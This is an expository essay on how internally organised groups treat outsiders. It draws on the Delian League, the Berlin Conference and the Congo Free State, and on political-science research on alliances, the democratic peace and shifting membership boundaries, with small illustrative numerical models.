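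Fear of Persia and the prospect of plunder held the members of the Delian League together at first, but fear of Athens gradually replaced them. When the island of Naxos tried to leave in about 470 BC, the Athenians besieged it and forced it back in. Thucydides calls this the first time they subjugated an allied city against the established rules. A few years later, Thasos rebelled after a quarrel with Athens over a mine and some markets. After a siege of more than two years, the Athenians made the Thasians pull down their walls, hand over their fleet and pay tribute.

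Thucydides partly blames the members of the Delian League for their subjection to Athens. Many disliked serving abroad and chose to pay instead, so their money built up the Athenian navy while their own forces weakened. Suppose that Athens has a military strength of 30 and ten allies have 5 each. Together the allies have 50, enough to restrain Athens. If each ally gives up 3 of its 5 and pays Athens to provide the same amount, Athens has 60 and the allies have 20. The league's total strength against Persia is still 80, but the allies are now too weak to refuse Athenian orders.

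Envoys from Mytilene, which rebelled in 428 BC, gave the Spartans a similar account. In Thucydides' version of their speech, they say that the only reliable basis for an alliance is equal fear on both sides, and that Athens had used the stronger allies to help subdue the weaker ones, leaving the strongest for last. By then the treasury had been in Athens for about 25 years, and Pericles, the city's leading politician, had put its revenue at some 600 talents a year. After Mytilene surrendered, the Athenian assembly voted to kill every man in the city. It reversed the decision the next day, but the Athenians still executed the men they held most responsible.

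Not every ally hated Athenian rule. The historian G. E. M. de Ste. Croix argued in 1954 that Thucydides exaggerated its unpopularity, and that ordinary people in many allied cities preferred Athens to their own oligarchs. Even so, a city that had to follow Athens's rules and pay it money, but could not leave and had no effective vote, was no longer a member in the sense used here.

Melos, a small island that Spartans had settled, had never joined the Athenian alliance. In 416 BC an Athenian fleet arrived and demanded tribute. In the debate that Thucydides composed, the Athenians say that justice arises only between parties of equal power, which is close to what Hume later wrote about creatures too weak to resist humans. The Melians ask to remain neutral. The Athenians answer that Melian friendship would harm them more than Melian hostility, because their subjects would see the friendship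 as a sign of weakness. The Melians refused to submit and held out for some months. When they surrendered, the Athenians killed the men they captured, enslaved the women and children, and sent 500 settlers.

Allied cities in the league supplied roughly half the heavy infantry for the attack on this outsider. If Thucydides has the motive right, the league was also the main reason for the attack, because the Athenians wanted to keep their own subjects obedient. A group that holds its members by fear may therefore be dangerous even to outsiders who have little worth taking, since it has to look frightening to its own members.

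Athens lost the Peloponnesian War in 404 BC. The historian Xenophon reports that its citizens expected to be treated as they had treated the Melians. Some of Sparta's allies asked for this, but the Spartans refused, citing what Athens had done for Greece against Persia. They also returned the surviving Melians to their island. The defeat is poor evidence that cruelty to the weak leads to punishment, since it had other causes and came too late to protect Melos.

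### The Berlin Conference

The European powers of the 1880s trusted one another far less than the five nations did. They wanted African territory and trade without fighting each other for them. From November 1884 to February 1885, delegates from 14 states, including the United States and the Ottoman Empire, met in Berlin at the invitation of the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, but no African government took part.

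In the resulting General Act, the signatories promised free trade in the Congo basin and free navigation on the Congo and Niger rivers. A power that claimed a new stretch of African coast had to notify the others and establish enough authority there to protect existing rights. The signatories also pledged to watch over the preservation of the "native tribes" and help suppress slavery.

The European powers drew most of Africa's borders in separate treaties before and after the Berlin Conference, not at the conference itself, as popular accounts sometimes suggest. The conference's rules on new claims covered only coasts. Europeans would probably have conquered much of Africa without it, since they were already competing for territory, but it made that competition safer for them.

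Agreement among conquerors can matter a great deal to the people they attack. Suppose that a territory is worth 6 to a conqueror, and that taking it costs 4 if the inhabitants fight alone and 8 if a rival power sells them modern rifles. The conqueror gains 2 if the rival agrees not to sell the rifles, and loses 2 if it sells them. If conquest costs the inhabitants 20, a conqueror that stood to gain 2 would still stay at home if γ, the weight it gives to their losses, were above 0.1. An agreement between the powers does not require even that much regard for the inhabitants.

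In 1890 the powers agreed in Brussels to restrict the sale of modern firearms across most of tropical Africa. They presented this as a measure against the slave trade, and slave raiders did use imported guns, but the restrictions also disarmed people resisting conquest. Menelik II of Ethiopia obtained large numbers of rifles from competing European suppliers and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Like the lysine buyers, he benefited when the other side failed to act together. By 1914, Ethiopia and Liberia were the only African states that Europeans did not control.

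### The Congo Free State

In the months around the conference, King Leopold II of Belgium won recognition for his private association as the government of the Congo basin. He told the powers that he would keep the region open to traders from every country and fight slavery. This suited governments that preferred a small country's king in the Congo to a strong rival, and the Congo Free State became, in effect, Leopold's personal property.

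From the early 1890s, the state claimed most of the rubber and ivory and forced villagers to collect rubber. Its soldiers and company guards took women hostage until the men met their quotas. The soldiers and guards also burned villages that resisted and cut off hands, sometimes from the living, to prove that they had not wasted cartridges. In 1904 the British consul Roger Casement published a report based on what he saw and on the testimony of Congolese witnesses. He and the journalist E. D. Morel led a campaign that helped push Belgium to take over the colony in 1908.

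Estimates of the loss of life in the Congo Free State run from about one million to more than ten million. Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) popularised the figure of ten million, relying on estimates that the population had fallen by half. The demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson worked backwards from later population data and estimated a fall of roughly one to five million. Nobody counted the inhabitants in 1885, so every total depends on a guess at the initial population. If about ten million people lived there in 1924, a starting population of 20 million implies a loss of ten million, while one of 12 million implies a loss of two million.

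Besides killings, the fall in population includes deaths from sleeping sickness and smallpox, which forced labour and flight helped to spread, and the effect of fewer births. Some of the fall came after Leopold had given up the colony, for example during the influenza of 1918. Estimates that extend the losses of the rubber districts to the whole country will be too high, since other districts suffered less, but the losses were catastrophic even by the lowest estimates.

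The Berlin signatories had promised to protect the Congolese, but the General Act gave no Congolese person a way to complain. Traders whom Leopold shut out could at least lobby their own governments, and some Liverpool merchants supported Morel. When Britain wrote to the other signatories in 1903 about abuses in the Congo, few showed any interest. Because the promise to protect the Congolese benefited only outsiders, it depended on a signatory caring enough to enforce it, and none did for most of two decades.

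### Different promises, different effects

Historical cases like these cannot show how alliances usually affect outsiders, because people remember the dramatic ones. Political scientists have therefore compiled records of treaties and conflicts since 1816. Many of these researchers study militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

Early studies of alliances and war gave conflicting results. Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, argued that researchers had grouped together promises with opposite effects. Potential attackers can judge from an alliance who is likely to join a fight, so its effect depends on what the members have promised to do. Leeds found that disputes were less likely to start when the potential target had allies pledged to defend it, and more likely when the challenger had allies pledged to join an attack or to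 stay neutral.

An invented example shows why. A challenger hopes to win a prize worth 10.

| Who fights | Challenger's chance of winning | Challenger's cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger and target only | 50% | 4 | 1 |
| An ally helps the target | 20% | 5 | −3 |
| An ally helps the challenger | 80% | 3 | 5, before sharing the prize |

If the probability that the target's ally will fight is q, the expected gain from an attack is 1 − 4q, which is negative when q is above 25 per cent. A defensive pact raises q. A neutrality pact between the challenger and that ally lowers q toward zero, which makes the attack worthwhile again even though the ally has only promised to stay out.

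Allies break their word often enough for q to matter. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) estimate that members honoured about two-thirds of the alliances triggered by war over the past two centuries. That rate would be more than enough to deter the challenger in the example. Alliances may also be more reliable than the estimate suggests, because attackers tend to choose victims whose allies they expect to stay out, and the estimate excludes pacts that prevented war.

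### The dispute over deterrence

Jesse Johnson and Leeds later studied defence pacts across the world from 1816 to 2001. They found that countries with such pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others (*Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace*, 2011).

Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers challenged the first of these findings in 2015. They favour the "steps-to-war" theory, which holds that an alliance alarms its rivals and so makes conflict more likely. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015), they found that forming a defensive alliance was associated with more disputes and more wars before 1945, and with fewer disputes but no fewer wars afterwards. In *Theory, data, and deterrence* (2017), Leeds and Johnson replied that their result survived many of the critics' changes to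 the research design. One change did affect the result, but they thought it was suited to testing the steps-to-war theory, not deterrence.

States that fear attack look for allies, which makes the raw figures hard to interpret. In another invented example, an alliance halves each allied state's risk of attack.

| | States | Attacked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened, with allies | 80 | 8 | 10% |
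| Threatened, without allies | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Safe, with allies | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Safe, without allies | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| All with allies | 180 | 9 | 5% |
| All without allies | 820 | 20 | 2.4% |

A researcher who saw only the last two rows would wrongly conclude that alliances double the risk. The opposite error can occur if governments refuse to ally with a state that looks likely to drag them into a war. The allied states will then be safer to begin with, and their pacts will seem more protective than they are.

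Researchers can measure an enemy's army and its distance, but they have no good measure of its intentions, which affect both the search for allies and the chance of attack. Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, tried to address this by modelling alliance formation and the start of disputes together. In the joint model, alliances neither deterred nor provoked aggression. The method depends on finding a factor that affects conflict only through alliances, and such factors are hard to find in international politics.

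The average may also hide opposite effects. In *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, James Morrow reanalysed the data from both sides of the debate and found suggestive evidence that alliances deter when the opposing states have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and provoke only when they do not. Benson and Smith (2025), in *The window before*, study the long process of putting an alliance into effect, before it has any deterrent benefit. An enemy that sees an alliance forming may also have reason to attack during this period.

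Miles Williams's textbook chapter *Alliances and War* calls the debate over how alliances affect war unsettled. Williams tested pairs of states from 1816 to 2014 and found that defensive alliances had no significant effect on who started a confrontation. He attributes this result to his imprecise measures, which counted any defensive treaty, whereas Johnson and Leeds had excluded, for example, secret pacts and pacts that would not apply against the particular challenger.

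### Organised for defence

Defensive alliances are a possible counterexample to the claim that organised groups always prey on others. Their members coordinate closely. In a 2024 article for general readers in Good Authority, Leeds mentions joint bases and peacetime planning, which make it easier for allied armies to fight together. Armies trained this way could also attack, but Johnson and Leeds found no general tendency for members of defence pacts to start more conflicts, and Williams, using a cruder test, did not find one either. Leeds describes the evidence that pacts embolden their members as mixed at best.

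This conclusion is safer than the claim that alliances deter. Even if Kenwick and his colleagues are right that alliances are followed by more disputes, the allies need not be predators, since a rival may start a dispute because it feels threatened.

Alliances can also restrain their members. Hwang (2025), in *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises*, found that between 1918 and 2016, weaker states were less likely to respond to international crises with force if they had a defence pact with a major power, especially during the Cold War. The stronger ally can threaten to withdraw its protection or its money. When Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt in 1956, the United States condemned the attack and pressed Israel to withdraw, although Britain and France were its NATO allies.

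A state may restrain its ally from attacking an outsider out of self-interest rather than concern for the outsider. Hwang lists the fear of being dragged into an unwanted war and the wish to keep the ally's forces directed at the common enemy. Britain and the United States discouraged their ally Pakistan from fighting India partly because they wanted it to focus on the communist states. India benefited, but the same motives would not protect an outsider whom the allies could attack easily and without distraction.

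A defensive treaty is a poor guide to what an alliance will become. The Delian League began as protection against Persia, but it later besieged Naxos for trying to leave. A NATO member, by contrast, may leave after giving a year's notice. When France withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966, its allies moved their headquarters to Belgium.

Most of these statistics cover conflicts between recognised states, so they leave out many of the outsiders who were easiest to harm. France fought to keep Algeria from 1954 to 1962, and Portugal fought independence movements in Angola, Guinea and Mozambique until 1974. Both were founding members of NATO, and either could appear as a peaceful ally in a count of disputes between states while its army fought people who had no state of their own.

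## Whether democracies carry their domestic norms abroad

France was a democracy while it fought to keep Algeria, and in the same years it was ending its long rivalry with Germany by treaty. Many political scientists think this contrast is typical. Democracies have hardly ever gone to war with one another, although they have fought many other states and peoples. This pattern, called the democratic peace, is the best historical evidence that how a society settles disputes at home can affect its conduct abroad.

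### Peace with democracies and peace in general

The claim that democracies rarely fight each other is much narrower than the claim that they are more peaceful in general. A country could stay at peace with every democracy and still attack dictatorships, so only the general claim would reassure outsiders of every kind.

The narrow claim that democracies do not fight each other has strong support. According to Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a Stanford review of the research, Dean Babst examined 116 major wars from 1789 to 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments. The political scientist Michael Doyle likewise found no war between liberal states since 1790. In *Liberal internationalism*, Doyle concedes that war between any two states in a given year is improbable anyway, but he finds it more striking that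 liberal states end up on the same side in world wars. In 1915, for example, Italy abandoned its alliance with Germany and Austria and joined Britain and France.

The evidence that democracies are more peaceful in general is much weaker. Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali found that between 1816 and 1976 democracies started and joined disputes about as often as other states, but were less likely to escalate them to war. R. J. Rummel, by contrast, found less violence by free states between 1976 and 1980. Doyle quotes his figures as 0.24 for free states, 0.26 for partly free and 0.61 for unfree, which add up to more than 1 and so cannot be simple shares of the violence. Rummel's five-year period also leaves out American interventions in Angola and Nicaragua, which fell just outside it, and the whole era of colonial wars. *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* reran a well-known 1992 study with newer data and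 found that the study's evidence for the general claim depended on the measure of democracy.

A 2025 preprint, *Democracy and Conflict*, is more favourable to democracies. It uses New York Times conflict reports to estimate that a transition to democracy reduces a country's conflict by 12.8 per cent in the short run and 37.2 per cent in the long run. But the estimate covers conflict in general, and much of the reduction may be in fighting within the country.

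### Schumpeter, Machiavelli and Kant

Doyle finds three accounts of how free states behave. One is by the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued in 1919 that capitalism and democracy together make people peaceful. In his view, work absorbs their energy and markets teach them to count costs. Only war profiteers and military aristocrats gain from war, and no democracy would accept its losses for the benefit of so small a group. Under free trade, a country can buy foreign raw materials as easily as if it owned the land they came from, which makes conquest pointless.

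If Schumpeter was right, democracies should be peaceful toward everyone. But he also wrote that if a region was too "backward" for ordinary trade unless it was colonised, it did not matter which civilised nation colonised it, as long as trade was free. He was considering the interests of the trading nations and leaving out those of the people they would colonise. He also noted, as evidence of American restraint, that the United States had left more than half of Mexico unconquered in the war of 1846–48.

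Niccolò Machiavelli, writing in Renaissance Florence, thought freedom at home made a state better at conquest. Citizens who know that nobody can arbitrarily take their lives or goods have more children and build up more property. Their republic can therefore equip large armies, and the soldiers fight hard because the state is their own. Machiavelli advised anyone who wanted an empire to copy Rome, where the common people shared power, rather than aristocratic Sparta or Venice. He also thought a republic could not safely stay small, since its neighbours would threaten it and its own ambitious citizens would turn on each other if they had no outlet abroad.

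The senate and consuls of Machiavelli's republic planned its expansion and managed the people, partly through religion, so it was not a democracy in the modern sense. Doyle suggests that where the people have more control, their caution may outweigh the elite's aggression. Athens fits this suggestion poorly, because its citizens voted directly for their wars.

Kant expected republics to form a growing peaceful union, and Doyle reads him as saying that this requires three things together. Republics are cautious because the citizens who would bear the burdens of a war have a say in whether it starts. They respect one another because each believes the other's government rests on consent. Trade gives both sides a material reason to avoid a quarrel.

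Caution alone does not prevent war, since voters may support a war they consider just or profitable. Doyle points out that elections only make foreign policy follow voters' preferences. If voters in a powerful democracy are selfish, a weak democracy with valuable resources is safe from them only while they gain more from peace than from attacking it.

### The wars of liberal states

Doyle concludes that liberal states have made a separate peace, which holds only among themselves. Many of their wars against nonliberal states were defensive. But Britain and France fought wars of colonial expansion throughout the nineteenth century, and the United States took California and much of what is now its Southwest from Mexico. It also waged what Doyle calls "a war of annihilation against the American Indians". The Haudenosaunee League had similarly kept peace among its members while destroying neighbouring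 confederacies.

Having free institutions of its own did not always protect a people from a liberal state. In 1827 the Cherokee Nation adopted a written constitution modelled on that of the United States, with an elected legislature and its own courts. The state of Georgia treated this as a challenge to its authority and extended its laws over Cherokee land. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, by a narrow margin in the House of Representatives. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokee to move west, and thousands died.

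Statistics on wars between states, like the figures on alliances, leave out most such cases. The omission makes autocratic empires look better too, so it does not follow that democracies were worse.

### Habits of compromise and the costs to voters

*Normative and Structural Causes of Democratic Peace, 1946-1986* (Maoz and Russett, 1993) compares two explanations for the democratic peace. The normative explanation is that states try to settle conflicts abroad by the methods they use at home. In a democracy, the loser of an election can try again and the winner does not destroy the loser. Two democracies in a dispute therefore expect each other to compromise, which makes violence less attractive to both.

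The institutional explanation is that democracies find it difficult to start a war. A democratic leader has to win over the public, the legislature and important interest groups, who will bear much of the burden, and this takes time. When both countries are democracies, diplomats can probably find a settlement before either is ready to fight.

Both explanations must also explain why democracies fight non-democracies. In the normative version, a democracy puts survival first and stops compromising when a rival would exploit it. In the institutional version, an autocrat who can mobilise quickly creates an emergency that lets the democratic leader bypass the usual procedures.

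This may explain hostility toward a powerful dictatorship, but it does not explain colonial conquest. Few of the peoples whom Britain and France conquered could have threatened either country's survival or forced an emergency on its parliament. Voters' expected losses do help explain these wars, because they deter attacks on weak outsiders less than attacks on strong ones. Suppose each voter would gain 2 from a war but lose 5 if the enemy is strong and only 1 if it is weak. Selfish voters will reject the first war and support the second. If the outsiders would lose 10 in the second war, voters will oppose it only if their regard for outsiders (γ) is above 0.1.

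Maoz and Russett tested their explanations on pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power. A militarised dispute occurred in 714 of their 36,162 yearly observations. More democratic pairs had fewer disputes even after the researchers allowed for wealth, economic growth, alliances, distance and relative power. In a separate data set on international crises, the result held only when they divided states into democracies and others. They found no wars between democracies.

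They then looked at pairs for which the two explanations led to opposite predictions. They measured institutional constraints by the limits on a government's power, and peaceful norms by three indirect indicators.

| Measure of peaceful norms | Yearly chance of a dispute with weak norms and strong constraints | Yearly chance with strong norms and weak constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lasting regimes | 2.89% | 2.11% |
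| Few political executions | 5.71% | 2.27% |
| Little domestic conflict | 3.96% | 1.97% |

On all three measures, strong norms were associated with fewer disputes than strong constraints were. Maoz and Russett concluded that norms were probably the better explanation, though both explanations had some support.

The measures of norms also apply to dictatorships, so they test more directly whether peaceful habits at home extend abroad. Among pairs that were not both democracies, the chance of a dispute was 2.48 per cent with few executions and weak constraints, and 5.91 per cent with more executions and strong constraints. But when the researchers measured norms by domestic conflict, such pairs had slightly more disputes if their norms were strong. These percentages also do not account for wealth, distance or alliances. And a regime may last for decades with little open conflict because people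 fear it, so stability and low domestic conflict do not necessarily indicate peaceful norms.

### Rival explanations

Some researchers think that democracies have stayed at peace with each other because they shared enemies. Gowa (2000), in *Ballots and Bullets*, found that democracies fought each other less than other states did between 1945 and 1980, but no less before 1914. This suggests that the Soviet threat kept them at peace. Maoz and Russett studied only the Cold War, so they could not compare periods. But they found that pairs of democracies still had fewer disputes after controlling for alliances, including indirect ones through the United States.

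Gartzke and Weisiger (2010), in *Permanent Friends?*, make a broader version of this argument. They argue that democracies have good reason to cooperate when they are scarce and autocracies are strong. As democracies multiply, the threat from autocracies recedes and democracies notice their differences, so the peace between them should weaken. Dafoe, Oneal and Russett, in *The Democratic Peace*, replied that corrected data and tests showed pairs of democracies becoming more peaceful as democracy spread after 1816.

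Christopher Layne attributed the peace between democracies to power and national interest. He studied four crises in which democracies came close to war, including the Trent affair of 1861, when a Union warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British mail steamer. He found little sign that leaders or the public held back because the other side was a democracy. This is good evidence against a strict taboo on such wars. But a norm of compromise might mainly help democracies settle quarrels before they become crises, and Layne's study would miss this effect because he chose cases in which war was near.

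Erik Gartzke argued in 2007 that economic development and open financial markets explain why advanced states rarely fight. In *Trade and War, Revisited*, Ito (2025) finds that trade between two democracies makes disputes less likely, but that the effect is weak or almost absent for other pairs. If so, trade cannot replace democracy as the explanation. Ito's result fits Kant's view that institutions, mutual respect and commerce must work together.

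Campbell, Cranmer and Desmarais (2018) challenge the democratic peace more radically in *Triangulating War*. They object to studying each pair of states separately, because two democracies fighting the same autocracy would waste their strength by fighting each other. They modelled the whole network of disputes from 1816 to 2001. Before they allowed for common enemies, two democracies had about 53 per cent lower odds of a dispute than a democracy and an autocracy. Once they did, this difference disappeared, and in their preferred model it reversed.

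One of the terms that Campbell and colleagues added counts fights between two states of the same type that share an enemy of the other type. If the democratic peace holds, such fights between democracies should be rare, so the model may attribute an effect of democracy to common enemies. Democracies may also share enemies because they are democracies.

Chiba and Gartzke (2021), in *Make Two Democracies and Call Me in the Morning*, explain why democracy's effect on peace is hard to measure. If shared interests make countries both democratic and peaceful, a researcher who ignores those interests will overstate the effect. But if democracy creates the shared interests, controlling for them removes part of the effect. Peace may also help democracy survive, since external threats tend to concentrate power in the central government.

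Chiba and Gartzke tried to avoid the problem by using national fertility rates, which they argue affect democratisation but do not directly affect war. They compared neighbouring states from 1960 to 2010, using only the differences in democracy that fertility could predict. Joint democracy did not make conflict less likely, and democracies were more likely than other states to attack democracies. They tested their assumption about fertility in several ways, but it remains demanding because fertility also affects the number of young men in a country and is closely related to its wealth.

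The strongest recent defence is Imai and Lo's *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021). They calculated that an overlooked factor could explain away the association between democracy and peace only if it were 47 times more prevalent among pairs of democracies than among other pairs. By this standard, the association is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer. When they checked known rival explanations decade by decade, only financial openness in the 1980s was strong enough to explain the association away, and only for one measure of democracy and one of conflict.

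This calculation makes a single overlooked cause unlikely, but it does not rule out that peace helps produce democracy. The effect may also vary with the kind of relationship, since *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025) sorts pairs of states into classes and finds that democracy has different effects in each. The association between democracy and peace is therefore much better established than any single explanation of it, though Gowa's result leaves some doubt about the years before 1914.

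### Presumed friends and presumed enemies

Doyle's own explanation depends on what liberal states believe about others. Because their own institutions rest on consent, they regard them as just, and they presume that other republics are also just and deserve accommodation. They think an illiberal government is already "in a state of aggression with" its own people, so they expect it to be aggressive abroad. Doyle calls these presumptions of amity and enmity, and adds that each may be accurate and may also be self-fulfilling.

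A government can treat two foreign countries very differently even if it cares equally about their people. Suppose that in a dispute it can either strike first, which is worth 0, or accept arbitration. Arbitration is worth 3 if the other side is honest and −9 if the other side uses the delay to prepare an attack. If p is the probability that the other side is honest, arbitration is worth 12p − 9 on average, so the government will accept it when p is above 0.75. A government that puts p at 0.9 for democracies and 0.5 for dictatorships will negotiate with the democracies and attack the dictatorships. A dictatorship that knows this has good reason to prepare an attack of its own.

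A government that cared about outsiders would also keep the peace with countries it trusts less. If striking first does 10 units of harm to the other country's people, and the government gives that harm a weight (γ) of 0.3, the strike is worth −3 to the government. It will then accept arbitration whenever its trust in the other country (p) is above 0.5.

Distrust cannot explain attacks on people too weak to do much harm. If treachery by the other side would cause a loss of only 1 instead of 9, the government should accept arbitration whenever p is above 0.25, even if γ is zero. Yet Doyle observes that liberal states invade weak non-liberal states, while they show striking distrust toward powerful ones. On his account, liberal states may also think that a government that does not represent its people has no right to be left alone, and so they have felt free to use force to promote democracy,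 protect property or defend individual rights. Doyle writes that some of these wars may free oppressed people, but that they can also cause enormous suffering. Kant considered such wars unjust.

On this account, peace depends on whether each state looks liberal to the other. John Owen, as summarised by Democracy Action Lab, argued that Britain and the United States could fight in 1812 because they did not see each other as liberal democracies. Weart (2001), in *Remarks on the Ancient Evidence for Democratic Peace*, makes a similar case about the Athenian invasion of Syracuse. Most of the evidence suggests that Syracuse was a democracy, but the Athenian assembly may not have thought it behaved like one.

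This version of the theory can become too easy to defend, because after any war between democracies one can find speeches in which each side called the other tyrannical. To test it fairly, researchers must establish how the two sides saw each other before the quarrel began. The presumption also gives leaders who want a war a reason to describe their target as undemocratic.

### Restraint toward similar states

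If people are mainly restrained toward those who resemble them, autocracies should also be gentler with one another. The evidence for this is mixed but fairly favourable. Gartzke and Weisiger review several studies in which pairs of autocracies had fewer conflicts than mixed pairs, although at least one study that used different categories did not find this. In Campbell and colleagues' analysis, before adjusting for common enemies, two autocracies had about 27 per cent lower odds of a dispute than a mixed pair, roughly half the reduction for two democracies.

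Similarity is probably not the whole explanation. In *An interactive model of democratic peace* (2021), David Altman and his co-authors found that fatal disputes became less likely as the average level of democracy in a pair of countries rose. Democracy Action Lab reports that similarity alone was not enough for peace.

Surveys give some idea of what ordinary voters think. Researchers have often asked people whether they would support military strikes on an imaginary country that is close to building nuclear weapons. American and British respondents were less willing to attack when they were told that the country was a democracy.

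Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024), in *Separate but Unequal*, argue that Americans' reluctance to attack democracies is largely a reaction to race. On their account, people assume that a democracy is mostly white, and those who consider their own culture superior are reluctant to attack it for that reason. In one of their two experiments, telling respondents that the population was mostly non-white reduced democracy's protective effect by 45.1 per cent.

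Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. In the other experiment, democracy lowered support for strikes by 0.31 points on the survey's scale when respondents knew nothing about the population's race, and by 0.25 when they did. The gap between these two effects is small enough that it could easily be chance. The reduction Rathbun and colleagues found in their larger survey fell just short of statistical significance. In an earlier study, only 16 per cent of respondents thought an imaginary democracy was likely to be mostly white, compared with 6 per cent for a non-democracy.

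These surveys favour Tomz and Weeks but do not exclude some effect of race. Analyses of written English are less consistent. Tomz and Weeks found that the link between democracy and whiteness in word associations depended on the list of racial terms. Kim (2026) then improved the method in *Racialization of the democratic peace in foundational embedding models* and concluded in favour of Rathbun and colleagues.

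Voters also distinguish between democracies. *The Ideological Peace*, a 2026 preprint, reports four survey experiments in two countries in which people were especially reluctant to fight a democracy whose politics matched their own on the left–right scale. A change of government abroad could therefore weaken their restraint, even if the country remained a democracy.

Chiba and Gartzke mention a result that does not fit the theory of similarity. When other researchers repeated the nuclear weapons experiment in China, which is not a democracy, respondents were also less willing to attack a democracy. They may have expected a democracy to be less dangerous. But if people everywhere felt this way and governments followed their wishes, democracies would have fewer conflicts with every kind of state, and most studies do not find that.

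Democracies seem to apply their domestic norms abroad only conditionally. At home, a party accepts defeat partly because it expects its opponents to do the same, and a democracy may compromise with foreigners only when it expects compromise in return. This could be prudent with a powerful dictatorship, but it gives little protection to a weak people whose institutions the democracy does not recognise or respect. Doyle doubts there is an easy remedy. A government could perhaps avoid reckless interventions if its leaders were freer of the legislature and its citizens cared less about the rights of individuals everywhere, but legislative constraints and belief in those rights also help keep the peace among liberal states.

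## Who counts as a member

A well-organised country can widen or narrow the group it treats as members, and the United States has done both. In 1924 Congress gave citizenship to all Native Americans born in the country who did not already have it, though some states still kept them from voting for decades. In 1942 the government sent about 120,000 people of Japanese descent to camps, and roughly two-thirds of them were American citizens.

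Moving the boundary between members and outsiders can change how people fare even if nobody's feelings change. Suppose a government gives the welfare of members a weight (α) of 0.8 and the welfare of outsiders a weight (γ) of 0.2. A dam would benefit the government by 3 and reduce the welfare of a valley's people by 5. If they are outsiders, the dam is worth 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 2, so the government builds it. If they are members, the dam is worth 3 − 0.8 × 5 = −1, so it doesn't. A politician who wants the dam may find it easier to persuade voters that the valley's people don't belong than to make voters care less about one another.

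### Rules for people who have never met

The best argument that large societies come to treat outsiders well starts from their size. Everyone in a village of 200 can know everyone else, but a city of a million contains about 500 billion pairs of people, nearly all of them strangers. Its courts and markets therefore need rules that apply to people regardless of their family and friends. A rule that sellers must give full weight to every buyer already protects a traveller from abroad, unlike a custom of honest dealing between cousins. General rules are also easier to apply, since nobody has to find out who the buyer is.

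The moral reflection that Singer describes in *The Expanding Circle* might then extend the habit. He compares reasoning to an escalator because people who step onto it may go further than they intended.

A membership rule can cover millions of strangers and still firmly exclude others. A border guard who checks passports ignores family ties but turns away people without the right papers. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, note that nations are examples of inclusiveness because they create strong ties among people who will never meet. Yet nationalism became enormously destructive once people combined it with the belief that nations must fight for survival. Expanding a group is progress for the people it takes in, but it can also make the group more dangerous to outsiders.

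In *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that the medieval Western Church gradually broke up Europe's clans by forbidding marriage between cousins and other relatives. People who could no longer depend on a clan joined guilds, chartered towns and universities, where they had to work with people outside their families. Over the centuries, in his account, Europeans became more willing to trust strangers and to judge everyone by the same rules.

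Henrich and his collaborators also ran bargaining games in societies ranging from foragers to wage earners. In one game, the first player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the second decides in advance which offers to accept. If the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing. Buchanan and Powell report that people from communities that depended more on markets were much more likely to treat an unknown partner fairly. They take this as evidence that moral habits depend on circumstances. It is weaker evidence about the treatment of outsiders, because the anonymous partner came from the player's own community. A large society needs this kind of fairness between members who don't know each other, but the games did not test how the same players would treat a foreigner.

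### Safety as a condition

Buchanan and Powell explain their theory of when moral concern widens by comparing people with water fleas. Some species of water flea grow spines and helmets only if their young detect chemical traces of predators, because armour takes energy to grow and slows a flea down. Buchanan and Powell think hostility to outsiders develops in a similar way, appearing where people grow up among signs of danger from other groups, such as infectious disease, raids and competition for scarce resources. Hostility also has disadvantages, since a group that attacks or shuns its neighbours cannot trade, intermarry or form alliances with them. Prehistoric people sometimes did all three, so a flexible response would have served them better than a fixed one.

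Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality a luxury good, likely to be common and stable only where people are fairly safe, healthy and well fed. Safety makes it possible, but people also need a reason to cooperate with strangers, which markets often provide, as well as means of communication and practice in seeing things from another's point of view. Buchanan and Powell add that favouritism toward one's own group seems to vary less between cultures than hostility toward others does. A safe society might thus bring γ up from below zero without bringing it anywhere near α.

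If this theory is right, internal coordination can help outsiders indirectly. A well-organised society can drain swamps, store grain and keep the peace, so its members have less to fear from strangers. But people react to the dangers they believe in, real or not. Buchanan and Powell describe how leaders who would gain from hostility can create it by spreading false alarms, and how a group that arms itself against an imaginary enemy may frighten its neighbours into becoming a real one. A well-organised society can spread an alarm quickly through its schools, newspapers and respected experts.

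People may also see members of their own society as a threat. In the early twentieth century, eugenicists in many countries taught that families with supposedly bad heredity were multiplying so fast that they would ruin civilisation. They compared these fellow citizens to plague carriers and parasites, in effect reclassifying them as outsiders, and argued that the emergency justified setting aside ordinary rights.

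The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any outbreak of hostility afterwards, since the speeches usually refer to some perceived threat. Buchanan and Powell reply that a theory may be useful even if no single observation could refute it. A fair test would still have to measure people's fears before the hostility began.

Another objection is that inclusive morality cannot last. In *Enlightened Tribalism*, Faria, Anomaly and Willy (2024) argue that disasters will eventually bring back scarcity, and that groups loyal to their own will outbreed generous ones in the meantime. They imagine a population where people with one cluster of genes cooperate with other groups only when their own group benefits, while people with another are generous even to those who never return the favour. Over time, the first cluster becomes more common. As real-world evidence, they cite the low birth rates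 of rich, individualistic countries and the high birth rates of poorer countries that they consider more tribal.

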